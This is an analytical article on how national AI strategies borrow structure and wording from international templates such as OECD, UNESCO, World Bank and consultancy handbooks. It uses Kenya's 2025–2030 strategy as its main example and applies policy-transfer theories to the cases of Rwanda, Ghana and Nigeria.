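# Template borrowing in national AI strategies and the assumptions that spread with it

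## National AI strategies and what goes into them

A national AI strategy sets out a government's goals for artificial intelligence (AI) across the country and how it plans to reach them. Most accounts treat Canada's, published in 2017, as the first. By the end of 2025 about 95 governments had one, from China and the United States to Lesotho and Tajikistan. The strategies are very similar. Most of them include an ambition to lead in AI, group their actions under headings such as skills, data and infrastructure, and list ethical principles that would fit equally well in another country's strategy.

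Governments could reach the same answers separately because they face the same technology, or they could copy. International organisations, donors and consultancies offer ready-made principles, questionnaires and handbooks, and officials read one another's strategies. A *template* is any outside text or method that supplies a strategy's structure, wording or targets. When two strategies look alike, a reader needs to know what their drafters borrowed, and which beliefs about AI came with it that nobody in the country checked.

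### What counts as a national AI strategy

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) examines how similar national AI strategies are, based on a search of all 205 UN member and non-member states. It includes a document only if it is strictly about AI and covers the entire country. The first condition rules out digital strategies that treat AI as one topic among many, such as Kenya's National Digital Master Plan 2022–2032. That plan called for a separate AI strategy, and the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) followed. The second condition rules out plans for one sector or one part of the state, such as Canada's AI strategy for its federal public service. A document that meets both conditions counts even if it is called an "action plan" or a "policy framework".

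A strategy is also different from a law. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some AI systems and puts duties on the makers of others. A strategy creates no offences or duties. It records what ministers intend to do, which often includes passing laws. Kenya had no AI-specific law when it published its strategy, which lists an "AI and Other Emerging Technologies Act" to be written once AI matures in the country. Japan, South Korea and Italy, which all have strategies, have each passed a national AI law, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute.

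A strategy can commit a government politically. If ministers name a responsible body, a date and a sum of money, auditors, journalists and donors can later ask about them. The money normally has to come through the ordinary budget. The Standard, a Nairobi newspaper, put the requirement for Kenya's strategy at 152 billion shillings, roughly $1.2 billion, over five years in *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. The strategy's table of contents has no heading for costs.

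### The count from 2017 to 2026

China and Finland published strategies in the same year as Canada. Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with 30 more strategies in preparation and five that governments had called for but not begun. These totals are slightly uncertain, because the study's appendix lists 93 countries with a strategy, not 95, and 32 with one in progress. No public text was available for the strategies of ten of these 93 countries.

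Counts of national AI strategies also depend on what qualifies as one. Kenya's drafters include Morocco and Tunisia among the African countries that have a strategy, while Faveri and Bhasin list both as still writing one. In *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counts Kenya as the sixteenth African country with a strategy. The database at *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps up to date, held over 1,000 entries from 69 countries and territories and the EU in March 2025. That total is much larger because it covers AI policies of every kind, including an ordinance from the municipality of Escobar.

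New strategies increasingly come from poorer countries. Emerging economies produced more than half of those adopted in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* chapter, and governments in sub-Saharan Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East are preparing more. About thirty governments were working on a first strategy a year ago, so the total in late 2026 is very likely above 95, though by how much is unclear.

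Faveri and Bhasin found that by 2025 most major economies had updated their national AI strategies or were doing so, giving more weight to computing power, data under national control, safety frameworks and the supply of skilled people. Canada updated its strategy in 2022 and launched another, *AI for All*, in June 2026. The new strategy has six pillars, and *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Aldane, 2026) reports that it has a ten-year horizon. Updating a strategy gives a government the chance to drop the parts that did not suit the country.

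### Kenya's strategy, heading by heading

Kenya's strategy is a good example because it has most of the usual parts and a great deal of local material. The information ministry launched it on 27 March 2025. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, which ran the drafting project with German and EU money, announced the launch in *Kenya launches National AI Strategy*. Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030*, a law-firm note for global companies, treats the strategy's governance, infrastructure and data pillars as part of a wider "localization of global AI governance norms".

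Replacing the country's name in a strategy is a rough test of how much of the text is local. If a passage still works with "Ghana" or "Peru" in place of "Kenya", almost any government could have published it. This does not prove copying, since two countries may need the same thing, but it shows which passages to check.

The introduction and rationale, the first two chapters of Kenya's strategy, define terms, list eight public concerns (including jobs, the digital divide and control over data) and explain why AI matters. Much of this would still make sense if another country's name replaced Kenya's. One long passage on how AI supports the Internet of Things, 3D printing and smart cities never mentions Kenya. Most of it appears again in the third chapter, under the heading "National Context", starting in mid-sentence. The drafters copied their own text, so the repetition is not evidence of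 an outside source, but it does show how little the passage depends on its place in the document.

These chapters also establish the *framing*, the way a document defines the problem and therefore what counts as a solution. Kenya's strategy describes a global AI race in which the country must produce technology as well as consume it. At the launch, William Kabogo, the minister responsible, said the question was "not whether we shall adopt AI but how we will shape it". Defining the problem this way leads more naturally to data centres, training and home-grown models than to keeping AI out of some public service. However, the strategy also proposes a mandatory ethical impact assessment for AI in the public sector, which could in principle lead to a decision not to use it.

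The third chapter, the situation analysis, is the part most specific to Kenya. It gives the shares of people with access to the internet (40.8%) and to 5G (0.6%), and describes Konza Technopolis, the state's planned smart city, and the geothermal power that could run data centres. Interviewees complained that donors coordinate poorly, that large technology firms corner the opportunities, and that many Kenyans who work in AI remain stuck in entry-level jobs such as labelling data. A generic handbook could not have supplied these details, but the chapter also relies on foreign frameworks and measures. One table sorts Kenyan findings under the five dimensions of a questionnaire from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and the next uses scores from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy.

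The strategy's projects did not always reflect local evidence. Participants in the town hall meetings asked the government to consider a welfare system for workers who lose their jobs to automation. The closest project is a review of several laws, including employment law.

**Vision.** The ministry wants Kenya to be "a regional leader in AI R&D, innovation and commercialization", for the sake of inclusive development. The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) lists this vision first among the strategy's "hits". It is also the easiest part to borrow. Rwanda's policy, which the Kenyan drafters quote, aims to make Rwanda a "leading African Innovation Hub", though the two countries can hardly both lead the continent. Faveri and Bhasin found an ambition to lead in 59 of the 74 strategies they coded.

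Kenya's strategy lists eight principles. Five could go into any national strategy unaltered: inclusivity and non-discrimination, participation, transparency and accountability, ethical and responsible AI, and environmental sustainability. These five resemble the principles that the OECD and UNESCO publish. The other three (cultural preservation, economic self-sufficiency and a "local first approach") look more Kenyan, but the strategy names no particular Kenyan value, language or institution under any of them, so Ghana could use them with a word or two changed.

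A *pillar* is one of the main headings under which a strategy groups its actions. Kenya's strategy has seven themes, made up of three pillars and four enablers, which are supports that cut across the pillars. Each theme has a goal, several objectives, "flagship projects" and key performance indicators, which measure progress.

| Theme | Role | Objectives | Projects or indicators with a number attached |
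|---|---|---|---|
| AI digital infrastructure | Pillar | 6 | Three AI-capable data centres and a chip factory within five years; two public-private projects; a 100% pass rate on cybersecurity audits |
| Data | Pillar | 3 | None |
| AI research and innovation | Pillar | 4 | A toolkit of cloud credits, data and other resources for 500 startups |
| Talent development | Enabler | 4 | None |
| Governance | Enabler | 4 | None |
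| Investments | Enabler | 3 | Training for 1,000 potential investors; publicity for 50 successful startups |
| Ethics, equity and inclusion | Enabler | 3 | None |

Most of the numbers are for buildings and business, and there are none under governance and ethics. Most indicators elsewhere give only a unit, such as the number of AI startups or of journal papers by local authors, with no starting value or target, so an official could report almost any result against them.

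The chip factory is the most ambitious entry, but the drafters give it only one line. Two chapters earlier, they list inconsistent electricity and water supplies among the country's limitations. Chip-making needs large, uninterrupted supplies of both, and the drafters do not explain how the factory would get them. Whether the idea came from another country's plan or from Nairobi, they assume the factory is feasible without showing why.

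The layout of Kenya's strategy resembles that of Egypt's, which the Kenyan drafters summarise. Egypt's strategy has four pillars and four enablers. Governance is an enabler in both countries, while data and infrastructure are enablers in Egypt and pillars in Kenya. The resemblance suggests that Kenya may have taken the scheme from Egypt, but does not prove it, because planners and consultants everywhere use pillars and enablers.

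Kenya's AI strategy names eight priority sectors, including common choices such as health, education and agriculture, and ties them to two national programmes, Vision 2030 and the Bottom-Up Economic Transformation Agenda. Its examples are more specific and include a maternal health chatbot in local dialects, farming advice turned into audio in local languages, and fertiliser recommendations. Any country with many languages and many small farms might want the same things, but here the strategy comes closest to describing services that Kenyans could one day use, or notice are missing.

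**Governing body and monitoring.** The plan is weak on both. The executive summary lists a monitoring and evaluation framework as a future milestone, so the indicators came out before there was a system for tracking them. No single body is responsible for the whole plan. The work is divided among a new AI risk and safety institute and two task forces, each inside a larger body that was itself still a proposal.

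Kenya's national AI strategy includes a survey of the region, which describes the African Union's Continental AI Strategy as offering "a template that can be quickly adapted to national AI strategies". The survey notes that the African Union's strategy encourages governments to set up national AI councils, but Kenya's list of flagship projects does not include one.

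## The templates that governments draw on

The African Union's strategy is only one of the outside texts Kenya's drafters could have used. Different kinds of template supply different parts of the finished document. Principles mostly end up in the ethics chapter, a questionnaire helps officials describe the state of AI in their country, and a handbook can supply the strategy's overall layout and a timetable for writing it.

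### Principles and recommendations

The earliest of the main templates is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, produced it in about a year. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Government delegates then turned the experts' work into a draft, which ministers adopted in May 2019. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes non-members of the OECD such as China, Russia and India, welcomed principles taken from the same text.

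The Recommendation has no legal force. Governments that sign up to it, which need not be OECD members, agree to promote it, and the OECD reviews how they carry it out. It contains two lists of five. The first list is for everyone who develops or uses AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democracy and the law, which covers fairness and privacy
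- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The second list, for governments only, recommends investing in AI research and development, fostering an "inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem" (mainly digital infrastructure and ways to share data), shaping the rules and policies around AI, building skills and preparing for changes in the labour market, and cooperating internationally. People who cite the "OECD AI Principles" usually mean the first list, but the second does more to organise a strategy because it is almost a table of contents. Five of Kenya's seven themes (infrastructure, data, research, talent and governance) would fit under its first four items.

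The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that generative AI counts. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) added or strengthened wording on misinformation, misuse, environmental sustainability and the ability to override a system that misbehaves. These changes can help to show which version a strategy borrowed from. If a strategy from 2025 repeats the OECD's wording but has none of the 2024 additions, its drafters may have worked from the old version, or from another country's strategy that was based on it.

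The OECD considers the Recommendation a success. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called the principles "a global reference point for AI policymaking" when the OECD announced the 2024 revision. A five-year review by the OECD (2024) found that they had become a useful reference for national policy, but the committee responsible for the review had also proposed the original text. The review also lists more detailed OECD guidance that drafters can use for each of the five recommendations to governments.

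UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence followed in 2021. *The AI Policy Playbook* (Anthony, Govender and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first globally accepted framework of principles for governing AI. It is about ethics, whereas the OECD's text combines ethics with advice on investment and skills. African states belong to UNESCO but not to the OECD, so a ministry in Accra or Kigali can cite the Recommendation as a text that its own government helped to adopt.

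### UNESCO's questionnaire

UNESCO has also turned its concern with ethics into a set of questions. Its Readiness Assessment Methodology helps a government work out how prepared the country is to use AI ethically and responsibly. About 50 countries had used it by 2025, according to Bjurman Bergman and Appaya (2025), in *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, the World Bank's handbook for policymakers. The questions fall under five dimensions:

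- legal and regulatory
- social and cultural
- economic
- scientific and educational
- technological and infrastructural

A country can carry out this assessment itself, unlike the rankings that outside bodies publish. The results then go into the part of the strategy that describes the country's starting point. Kenya's table of findings took only its arrangement from UNESCO and filled it with Kenyan content.

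The questions in a template can still influence the strategy. When officials answer that their country lacks a particular law or institution, the absence looks like a gap, and a strategy is largely a plan for filling gaps. Problems that no question covers are easier to leave out. The strength of this effect probably depends on how much other evidence the drafters collect. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya place UNESCO's questionnaire in an early stage of the work and recommend combining such assessments with interviews, workshops and a review of existing policies.

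### Handbooks for drafters

The World Economic Forum's *A Framework for Developing a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019) was an early attempt at a general method, intended for governments that had no strategy or had only begun one. Its lead authors, Lofred Madzou and Punit Shukla, studied strategies from countries including Canada, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, interviewed officials who had worked on them, and selected the elements they judged best. They call the result a "minimum viable" strategy, a startup term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing.

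A government that follows the framework starts with its long-term priorities and a "SWOT" analysis, a list of the country's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. It then sets targets for capacity, investment, adoption and regulation. After that it writes plans in five areas, which the Forum calls key dimensions:

- data-protection laws and ethics
- research, with links between universities and industry
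- preparing the workforce
- investment in a few strategic sectors
- international collaboration

The last step is an implementation plan with a timeline, a budget, a responsible body and a role for each party. The Forum illustrates the five areas with extracts from real strategies, such as China's regulatory plans, Canada's research goals and Japan's forecasts of how many specialists it would need. The Forum acknowledges that "no two national strategies are alike in most respects", but considers a strategy incomplete if it leaves out any of the five areas.

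*An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021) is closer to a survey than a manual. It is one of a set of tools that the OECD offers policymakers, and it follows a policy through four stages: design, implementation, monitoring and international cooperation. The implementation part covers research, data, infrastructure, help for bringing AI to market, and skills. An annex describes schemes that other governments could imitate, such as Finland's free online course in the basics of AI, which attracted more than 100,000 people.

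The note relies on the OECD's database of national policies, which held over 620 entries at the time. In the database, the OECD maps each country's initiatives onto its own five recommendations to governments. This makes policies easy to compare, but officials who browse them there will tend to see national strategies that resemble the OECD's list, partly because the OECD sorted them that way.

The World Bank's handbook, written for low- and middle-income countries, is the most complete of these texts. It follows the Bank's earlier review of national strategies, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Development on the Post COVID 19 Era* (2021). The handbook derives its "building blocks" from more than 30 strategies. The four foundations are connectivity (including electricity), compute, context (local data) and competency (skills). The two enablers are "responsible AI" and an innovation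 ecosystem. The remaining blocks are use cases, such as farming, online public services and medical diagnosis, and the people and organisations involved.

The process has seven modules, and Bjurman Bergman and Appaya estimate that governments usually need 8 to 10 months to develop a strategy:

1. Set up a responsible body and a task force.
2. Map existing policies, stakeholders and the state of AI in the country.
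3. Write the objectives, mission and vision.
4. Choose priority sectors, use cases and pillars.
5. Find gaps in current policy and define actions.
6. Plan the implementation, indicators and communications.
7. Launch the strategy, monitor it and adjust.

The handbook recommends five to eight pillars because a small number is easier to understand and measure. Kenya's seven themes fall within that range. An annex contains sample terms of reference for the task force, which begin with the purpose of developing "a [No of Years] year Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Country X". The main diagram has a vision at the top. It describes responsible AI that drives sustainable and inclusive economic development and mentions no country, so a government could adopt it unchanged.

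Some of the suggested questions also point towards particular answers. In the SWOT section, one question under "opportunities" is how the country can position itself as a leader in AI, regionally or globally. An official who answers it will write down an ambition to lead, even if nobody in the country had proposed one. Most strategies written before the handbook already included such an ambition, so the handbook did not start the habit, but it may well help to keep it going.

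The World Bank's building blocks are the areas that appear most often in existing strategies, but frequency does not show that something works. The Bank notes that most AI strategies have had little time for implementation, and advises governments to learn from older plans for broadband, online services and digital identity. With few results to go on, it understandably counted what governments had written, but the blocks are still best read as a description of common practice.

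*The AI Policy Playbook* is deliberately looser and has no set pillars. Germany's development agency, GIZ, supported and co-published it with a network of AI policymakers from Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda. Anthony and colleagues interviewed officials who had helped write their countries' policies. Their four main conclusions were that governments should follow their country's own needs, make the policy practical and affordable, listen to a wide range of groups, and teach policymakers enough about AI to do the work. Much of the advice covers matters that the other handbooks barely mention, such as avoiding the months before an election and giving responsibility to officials who will stay on after a change of government. The playbook also recommends starting from national rules for writing policy, as Ghana did with its guidelines.

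### Consultancies and regional bodies

Consultancies write templates as well as advising on individual strategies. The *Playbook for National AI Strategy and Implementation* (2026), by Boston Consulting Group and Japan's development agency, JICA, is aimed at poorer countries. It presents five pillars as JICA's own framework: policy and global partnership, competitiveness, enablers (skills and finance), infrastructure (data and computing), and safety and governance. Its advice on carrying out a strategy has three steps: prepare, execute and sustain.

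The playbook attaches questions to each pillar, such as whether to build AI models at home or adapt foreign ones, and which sectors to serve first. This leaves more to the government than the World Economic Forum's list does, because countries could reasonably give different answers. But most of the questions assume that the country will pursue AI. The first question is "What national outcomes are we trying to achieve with AI?", which gives a health ministry no obvious place to say that it would benefit more from extra nurses.

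In one of the case studies, Egypt's communications ministry and JICA looked in 2024 for projects to carry out the country's 2019 strategy. They cut more than 100 ideas to 11 and then chose four, including software to help public hospitals detect disease early. The criteria included social and economic impact and how well a project matched JICA's "areas of excellence". It is sensible for a donor to offer what it does well, but a different donor using the same method might have chosen different projects.

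Regional bodies also have templates. The African Union produced a conceptual framework for AI in 2023 and built its Continental AI Strategy on it in 2024. According to Anthony and colleagues, the strategy aims to use AI for Africa's social and economic development while setting out the legal safeguards that people need. ASEAN, Southeast Asia's regional association, published a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024. In Cartagena the same year, 17 Latin American countries signed a declaration on AI that commits them to a joint ethical framework.

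Unlike a consultancy's playbook, these texts are made with the participation of governments in the region, so a Kenyan or Ghanaian ministry that follows the African Union's strategy is partly following a plan its own government had a chance to influence. Such texts can also save small ministries from choosing between the approaches of larger powers. Anthony and colleagues warn officials to think critically about pressure to adopt the first policies to emerge from places such as the EU, China or the United States.

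### The pillars side by side

The table compares the five general templates that divide AI policy into headings. *The AI Policy Playbook* is left out because it has no fixed pillars, and the regional texts are left out because each is for one part of the world.

| Subject | OECD recommendations | World Economic Forum | Galindo and colleagues | Bjurman Bergman and Appaya | BCG and JICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
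| Skills and jobs | Own heading | Own heading | Own heading | Own heading ("competency") | Under "enablers" |
| Research | Own heading | Own heading | Own heading | Under "innovation ecosystem" | Under "competitiveness" |
| Rules and ethics | Own heading | Own heading, with data protection | Spread over several headings | Own heading ("responsible AI") | Own heading ("safety and governance") |
| Data | Under "ecosystem" | Data protection, under ethics | Own heading | Own heading ("context") | Under "infrastructure" |
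| Computing and networks | Under "ecosystem" | No heading | Own heading | Two headings ("connectivity" and "compute") | Under "infrastructure" |
| Use in chosen sectors | No heading | Own heading | Under research | Own heading ("use cases") | Under "competitiveness" |
| Finance for startups | No heading | No heading | Under "enabling environment" | Under "innovation ecosystem" | Under "enablers" |
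| International cooperation | Own heading | Own heading | Own heading | No heading, but a separate chapter | Own heading, with policy |
| Electricity | No heading | No heading | No heading | Under "connectivity" | No heading |

Skills, research, rules and data appear in all five templates. Only the World Bank's handbook mentions electricity in defining a heading, although a power shortage would hold up many of the other plans, as Kenya's chip factory suggests. Only BCG and JICA make the strategy itself part of a pillar. UNESCO's questionnaire overlaps with the table on law, science, education and technology, but none of the five has a heading that matches its social and cultural dimension.

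The common headings are weak evidence of copying, since any government that wants to use AI needs skilled people, data and some rules. The way a template groups its subjects is more distinctive. Another author could easily have separated data protection from ethics, or skills from startup finance. If a strategy repeats an unusual grouping, and especially its label, the drafters are more likely to have worked from the template.

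Kenya's strategy cannot have drawn on the published version of the World Bank's *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which came out in June, about three months after Kenya's launch. Kenya's themes still fit the handbook's building blocks quite well, and both documents use the word "enablers". The Kenyan drafters could have seen earlier World Bank material, or both documents could reflect ideas that were already common.

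### How the templates borrow from one another

The common ideas come from a fairly small number of sources. Several later texts draw on the OECD's 2019 text, including the G20's principles, which were taken from it, and the G7's 2023 principles for companies that develop advanced AI, which build on it. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya recommend that governments base their approach on international texts such as the OECD's and UNESCO's, adapted to local conditions. BCG and JICA recommend integrating the OECD and G7 principles into national policy and aligning national ethics frameworks with the OECD and UNESCO.

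The World Economic Forum published its framework three months after the OECD adopted its Recommendation. The framework's bibliography includes the OECD's collection of national AI initiatives, a readiness index from Oxford Insights, and recommendations for a US strategy from the chip maker Intel. Its acknowledgements include officials from Singapore and from CIFAR, the research institute that led Canada's strategy, as well as a director at Deloitte and a former GIZ adviser. Such links have continued. KPMG's website hosts the Forum's *Blueprint for Intelligent Economies*, and PwC has described the Forum as an adviser on AI policy in some cases.

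National strategies are the other main source. The Forum and the World Bank each started from existing strategies, and BCG and JICA drew on JICA's work in Indonesia, Vietnam, Egypt and India. Ideas therefore pass from early strategies into handbooks and then into later strategies. Finland's 2017 strategy contained a SWOT analysis, which the Forum reprinted as a model in 2019. The World Bank's handbook also recommends a SWOT analysis, using Sri Lanka's as its example, and Rwanda and Ghana each carried one out. This doesn't prove that Rwanda learned the method from Finland, because business schools have taught it for decades.

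As a result, two strategies may be similar because they draw on the same earlier document, even if neither government read the other's text. A drafter can also repeat an OECD phrase without having opened the OECD's document. The loop also makes the World Bank's count of common themes harder to interpret. If 30 strategies all have a section on research, the 30 governments may not have decided independently that research deserves one, since some of the drafters probably had the OECD's list in front of them.

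Errors can spread the same way, and the World Bank's handbook seems to contain one. In an annex with examples of how five countries train people in AI, the entry for Brazil includes fellowships, "Presidential awards" for young academics and a rule that agencies must report their plans every year. This closely matches the executive order on American leadership in AI that Donald Trump signed in February 2019, in places almost word for word, so a ministry that copied the entry could adopt American policy believing it was Brazilian. Most likely, Brazil's strategy described the American order as a foreign example, and the handbook, which credits the translation to a language model, presented it as Brazil's own policy by mistake.

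### The option of having no strategy

Defenders of these templates can point out that they are not offered as a universal answer. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya write near the start that the handbook "does not presume that every country needs a national AI strategy". They explain in some detail how a country can instead rely on rules for particular agencies and sectors, non-binding guidance, executive orders and international frameworks, or put AI into a wider digital strategy. They think a national strategy works best where there is some central leadership and agreement between levels of government, and they want governments to reconsider from time to time whether they need one.

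The caveat is mostly about the form that AI policy takes. The same document says that most countries would benefit from a "strategic approach", and it warns that countries which delay adopting AI may struggle to create jobs. The practical tools also favour writing a strategy. The first of the seven modules covers choosing a responsible body and appointing a team, and none covers deciding whether to go ahead. An official who starts with the sample terms of reference for Country X will begin writing a strategy without having seen the alternatives in the introduction.

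In another template, the World Economic Forum strongly encourages all countries to write a national AI strategy as part of their duty to citizens, "not to win the global AI race". BCG and JICA regard a clear strategy as the cornerstone of a country's work on AI, but advise revisiting their playbook as the technology changes.

Anthony and colleagues take the idea of doing without a strategy most seriously. They reject any "universal or predetermined formula" and suggest that existing regulators could examine how AI affects their own fields. They also see a risk in waiting, since companies abroad may set the rules in the meantime. Their best example is Kenya, where people in government, industry, universities and civil society agreed in 2022 that the country needed to shape its use of AI. With elections approaching, they judged it the wrong time to begin a national policy, so they wrote a practical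 guide for people who build and use AI, with advice on raising money, protecting data and working together. The national strategy came three years later.

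## How a template gets into a national strategy

The same OECD principle can reach two strategies by different routes. In one ministry, an official may have studied how another country applied it. In another, a donor's adviser may have suggested it at a workshop, or the minister may have wanted a strategy that resembled other countries'. The finished texts can look identical, so a researcher needs the drafting record to tell these cases apart: the terms of reference, minutes, contracts, early drafts, consultation responses and recollections of the people involved.

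Political scientists and sociologists have several theories of how policies spread, most of them older than AI policy. Each predicts different evidence of how a template gets into a national strategy.

### Theories of how policies spread

*Lesson-drawing*, a term from the political scientist Richard Rose, is the most deliberate way for officials to borrow a policy. Officials who are dissatisfied with something at home look for a place where a policy works, find out why it works there, and judge whether the same conditions hold in their own country. They may then copy the policy, adapt it, combine it with others or decide against it.

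David Dolowitz and David Marsh define the wider idea of *policy transfer*, roughly, as the use of knowledge about policies in one place to make policy in another. They arrange cases on a scale from lesson-drawing, which is voluntary, to the imposition of a policy by an outside power. In between are governments that carry out a treaty they have signed, accept a lender's conditions, or adopt a policy because they fear for the country's reputation. Most national AI strategies probably belong in the middle, because nobody forces a country to have one but few ministers feel free to ignore the subject.

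*Policy diffusion* is the pattern in which one government's adoption of a policy makes adoption by others more likely. Researchers usually study it across many countries at once, and they separate four mechanisms:

- **Learning:** officials change their minds about a policy after seeing its results elsewhere.
- **Competition:** governments adopt a policy so as not to lose investment, trade or skilled people to rivals.
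- **Coercion:** a powerful state or lender makes it costly not to adopt the policy.
- **Emulation:** governments adopt a policy because respected governments have it, whatever its results.

Learning and emulation are easy to confuse because officials cite foreign examples in both cases, but what they cite can help tell the two apart. An official who mentions how many people took Finland's free AI course is at least citing a result, while one who mentions only that dozens of countries have a strategy is citing how common strategies are.

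*Isomorphism* is the tendency of organisations to grow alike for reasons other than efficiency. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three sources of it in 1983. Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by bodies that an organisation depends on, mimetic isomorphism from imitating others when the right course is unclear, and normative isomorphism from shared professional training and networks. Mimetic isomorphism is close to emulation. Normative isomorphism differs because it needs no decision to borrow. A planner who learned to work with pillars and SWOT analyses will use them in any strategy, even without a handbook.

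Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why reforms fail in developing countries, extended the idea with *isomorphic mimicry*. Some harmless snakes have evolved the colours of venomous ones. A government can likewise adopt the outward form of a capable institution, and gain the approval that goes with it, without being able to do the institution's work. The text of a strategy alone can't confirm such mimicry, because that depends on what the document is for and what happens afterwards.

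Scholars of *translation* argue that people reinterpret a policy each time it moves to another country, rather than adopting it unchanged. A borrowed phrase can end up with a meaning that its original writers would not recognise. Translation describes what happens to a policy's content, so it is compatible with any of the motives above.

It is also possible that governments with similar problems found similar answers independently. The table lists the evidence a researcher would look for in each case.

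| Explanation | Expected in the drafting record | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson-drawing, or diffusion by learning | A comparison of named policies, evidence of their results, an option turned down for a reason | Foreign examples with no results |
| Coerced transfer | A treaty duty, a loan condition or a penalty for refusing | Other governments refused at no cost |
| Competition | Named rivals, and offers to investors that respond to theirs | No interest in what neighbours are doing |
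| Emulation, or mimetic isomorphism | Lists of countries that already have a strategy | Officials drop a popular feature as unsuitable |
| Normative isomorphism | The same advisers, courses or handbooks behind several strategies, and no debate about layout | A real argument over how to organise the document |
| Isomorphic mimicry | Careful plans for the launch but none for staff or money; later, bodies that exist only on paper | Funded bodies doing the work |
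| Translation | Successive drafts in which a borrowed term changes meaning or gains a local institution | Borrowed passages that survive every draft intact |
| Independent choice | Local proposals that predate any contact with the template | Distinctive wording that matches an outside text |

One strategy can fit several rows. Its ethics chapter may come from UNESCO's text while its choice of sectors comes from a national plan, and different people may have written each part. Governments rarely publish minutes or early drafts, so most of what researchers know about drafting comes from interviews and from official accounts, which tend to stress consultation.

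### Rwanda and Ghana

Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye, a postdoctoral researcher at University College Dublin, studied how Rwanda and Ghana wrote their AI policies. He summarises his findings in UCD's *AI policies in Africa* (2025).

Rwanda developed its policy in consultation with local and foreign bodies, including the ICT ministry, the Rwandan Space Agency, The Future Society (a non-profit that works on AI governance) and FAIR Forward, an AI programme run by the German development agency GIZ. Ghana's strategy for 2023 to 2033 came out of workshops that its communications ministry held with startups, academics, telecom companies and public bodies.

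Rwanda and Ghana both adopted widely recognised principles on privacy, bias and human rights, linked AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and have set up or plan a "responsible AI" office. Rwanda's principles follow UNESCO's recommendations, while Ghana's strategy stresses "trustworthy AI", a phrase that the OECD also uses. Kwarkye describes Ghana's workshops as mostly domestic, so knowing who attended is not enough to establish where the phrase came from. Participants may have picked it up from their reading or professional contacts, as the theory of normative isomorphism would predict.

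Rwanda and Ghana differ mostly on what AI is for and whom to trust. Rwanda ties control over data to national security, a link Kwarkye traces to the country's history of identity-based violence, including the 1994 genocide. Ghana presents AI as a way to attract foreign investment. Kwarkye calls Rwanda's attitude to global technology powers "defensive" and Ghana's "accommodative". Rwanda concentrates on immediate problems such as rural healthcare and food security, while Ghana plans for wider use in finance, transport, education and government. He concludes that AI policymaking is "profoundly political", shaped by institutional interests and competing ideas of the future.

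This is good evidence for translation. Many governments want data under national control, but Rwanda has a local reason for wanting it. Rwanda also had the more visible foreign help, so outside advisers evidently did not prevent local politics from shaping the document. Kwarkye finds that Rwanda chooses partners that let it follow its own policy, which puts it nearer the voluntary end of Dolowitz and Marsh's scale than the presence of a German agency might suggest.

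The contrast is only partial. Rwanda also aims to lead Africa in innovation, so competition for investment and prestige matters there too. Rwanda's history also does not fully explain its interest in controlling data, since governments without that history have demanded the same control. The case would be much stronger if early drafts showed when the security argument appeared and who proposed it.

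The responsible AI offices are the obvious place to look for mimicry. In April 2025, the structure of Ghana's office was still under legislative review. An office that appears only in speeches would fit Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock's description of mimicry, but one with a budget and the power to stop a project would not.

### Donors in the room

Kiito Shilongo, a senior tech policy fellow at Mozilla, thinks "copying" is the wrong word for what African governments do. In Techpoint Africa's *Africa's AI policy*, she explains that people from foreign development agencies, such as Germany's and France's, help make the policy. They bring knowledge, ideas and their own countries' interests, and they draw on what they have already done at home.

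If she is right, a template can enter a strategy through conversation. For example, an adviser suggests an ethics board because Berlin has one, the group likes the idea, and a local official writes the paragraph. No sentence in it matches a foreign document, and the official may honestly deny having copied anything. Comparing texts or searching the strategy's footnotes would miss this, so a researcher would need the minutes or an account from someone who was there.

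Shilongo was speaking generally and did not trace a particular clause to a particular adviser, but the arrangement she describes is fairly common. German and EU money paid for the drafting project in Kenya, and GIZ supports a network of policymakers that includes officials from Rwanda and Ghana. This is coercion in Dolowitz and Marsh's sense only if the money depended on the content. The influence comes earlier, when the group decides which options to discuss.

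She is more worried about who is missing. She says that governments often open consultations for only a month, while the EU's can last up to six months, and that the African Union did not respond when she and her colleagues tried several times to work with it. Agbo Obinnaya, who runs a Nigerian AI startup, also wants a say in policies that affect companies like his. Foreign advisers have more influence when few local people can disagree with them.

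Direct copying does happen in related fields. Nigeria's 2019 data protection regulation closely followed the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and Techpoint Africa describes some of its language as almost word for word. The Nigerian regulation reproduced the European definitions and consent rules but, according to the same article, imposed no strong penalties and no duty to report data breaches. This looks like mimicry, since the regulation kept the form of the European law without its enforcement. It could also be translation, if the drafters left out duties that they knew a small regulator could not enforce. The text alone is not enough to tell which it was, because the difference depends on what the drafters intended.

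### Invitations from regional bodies

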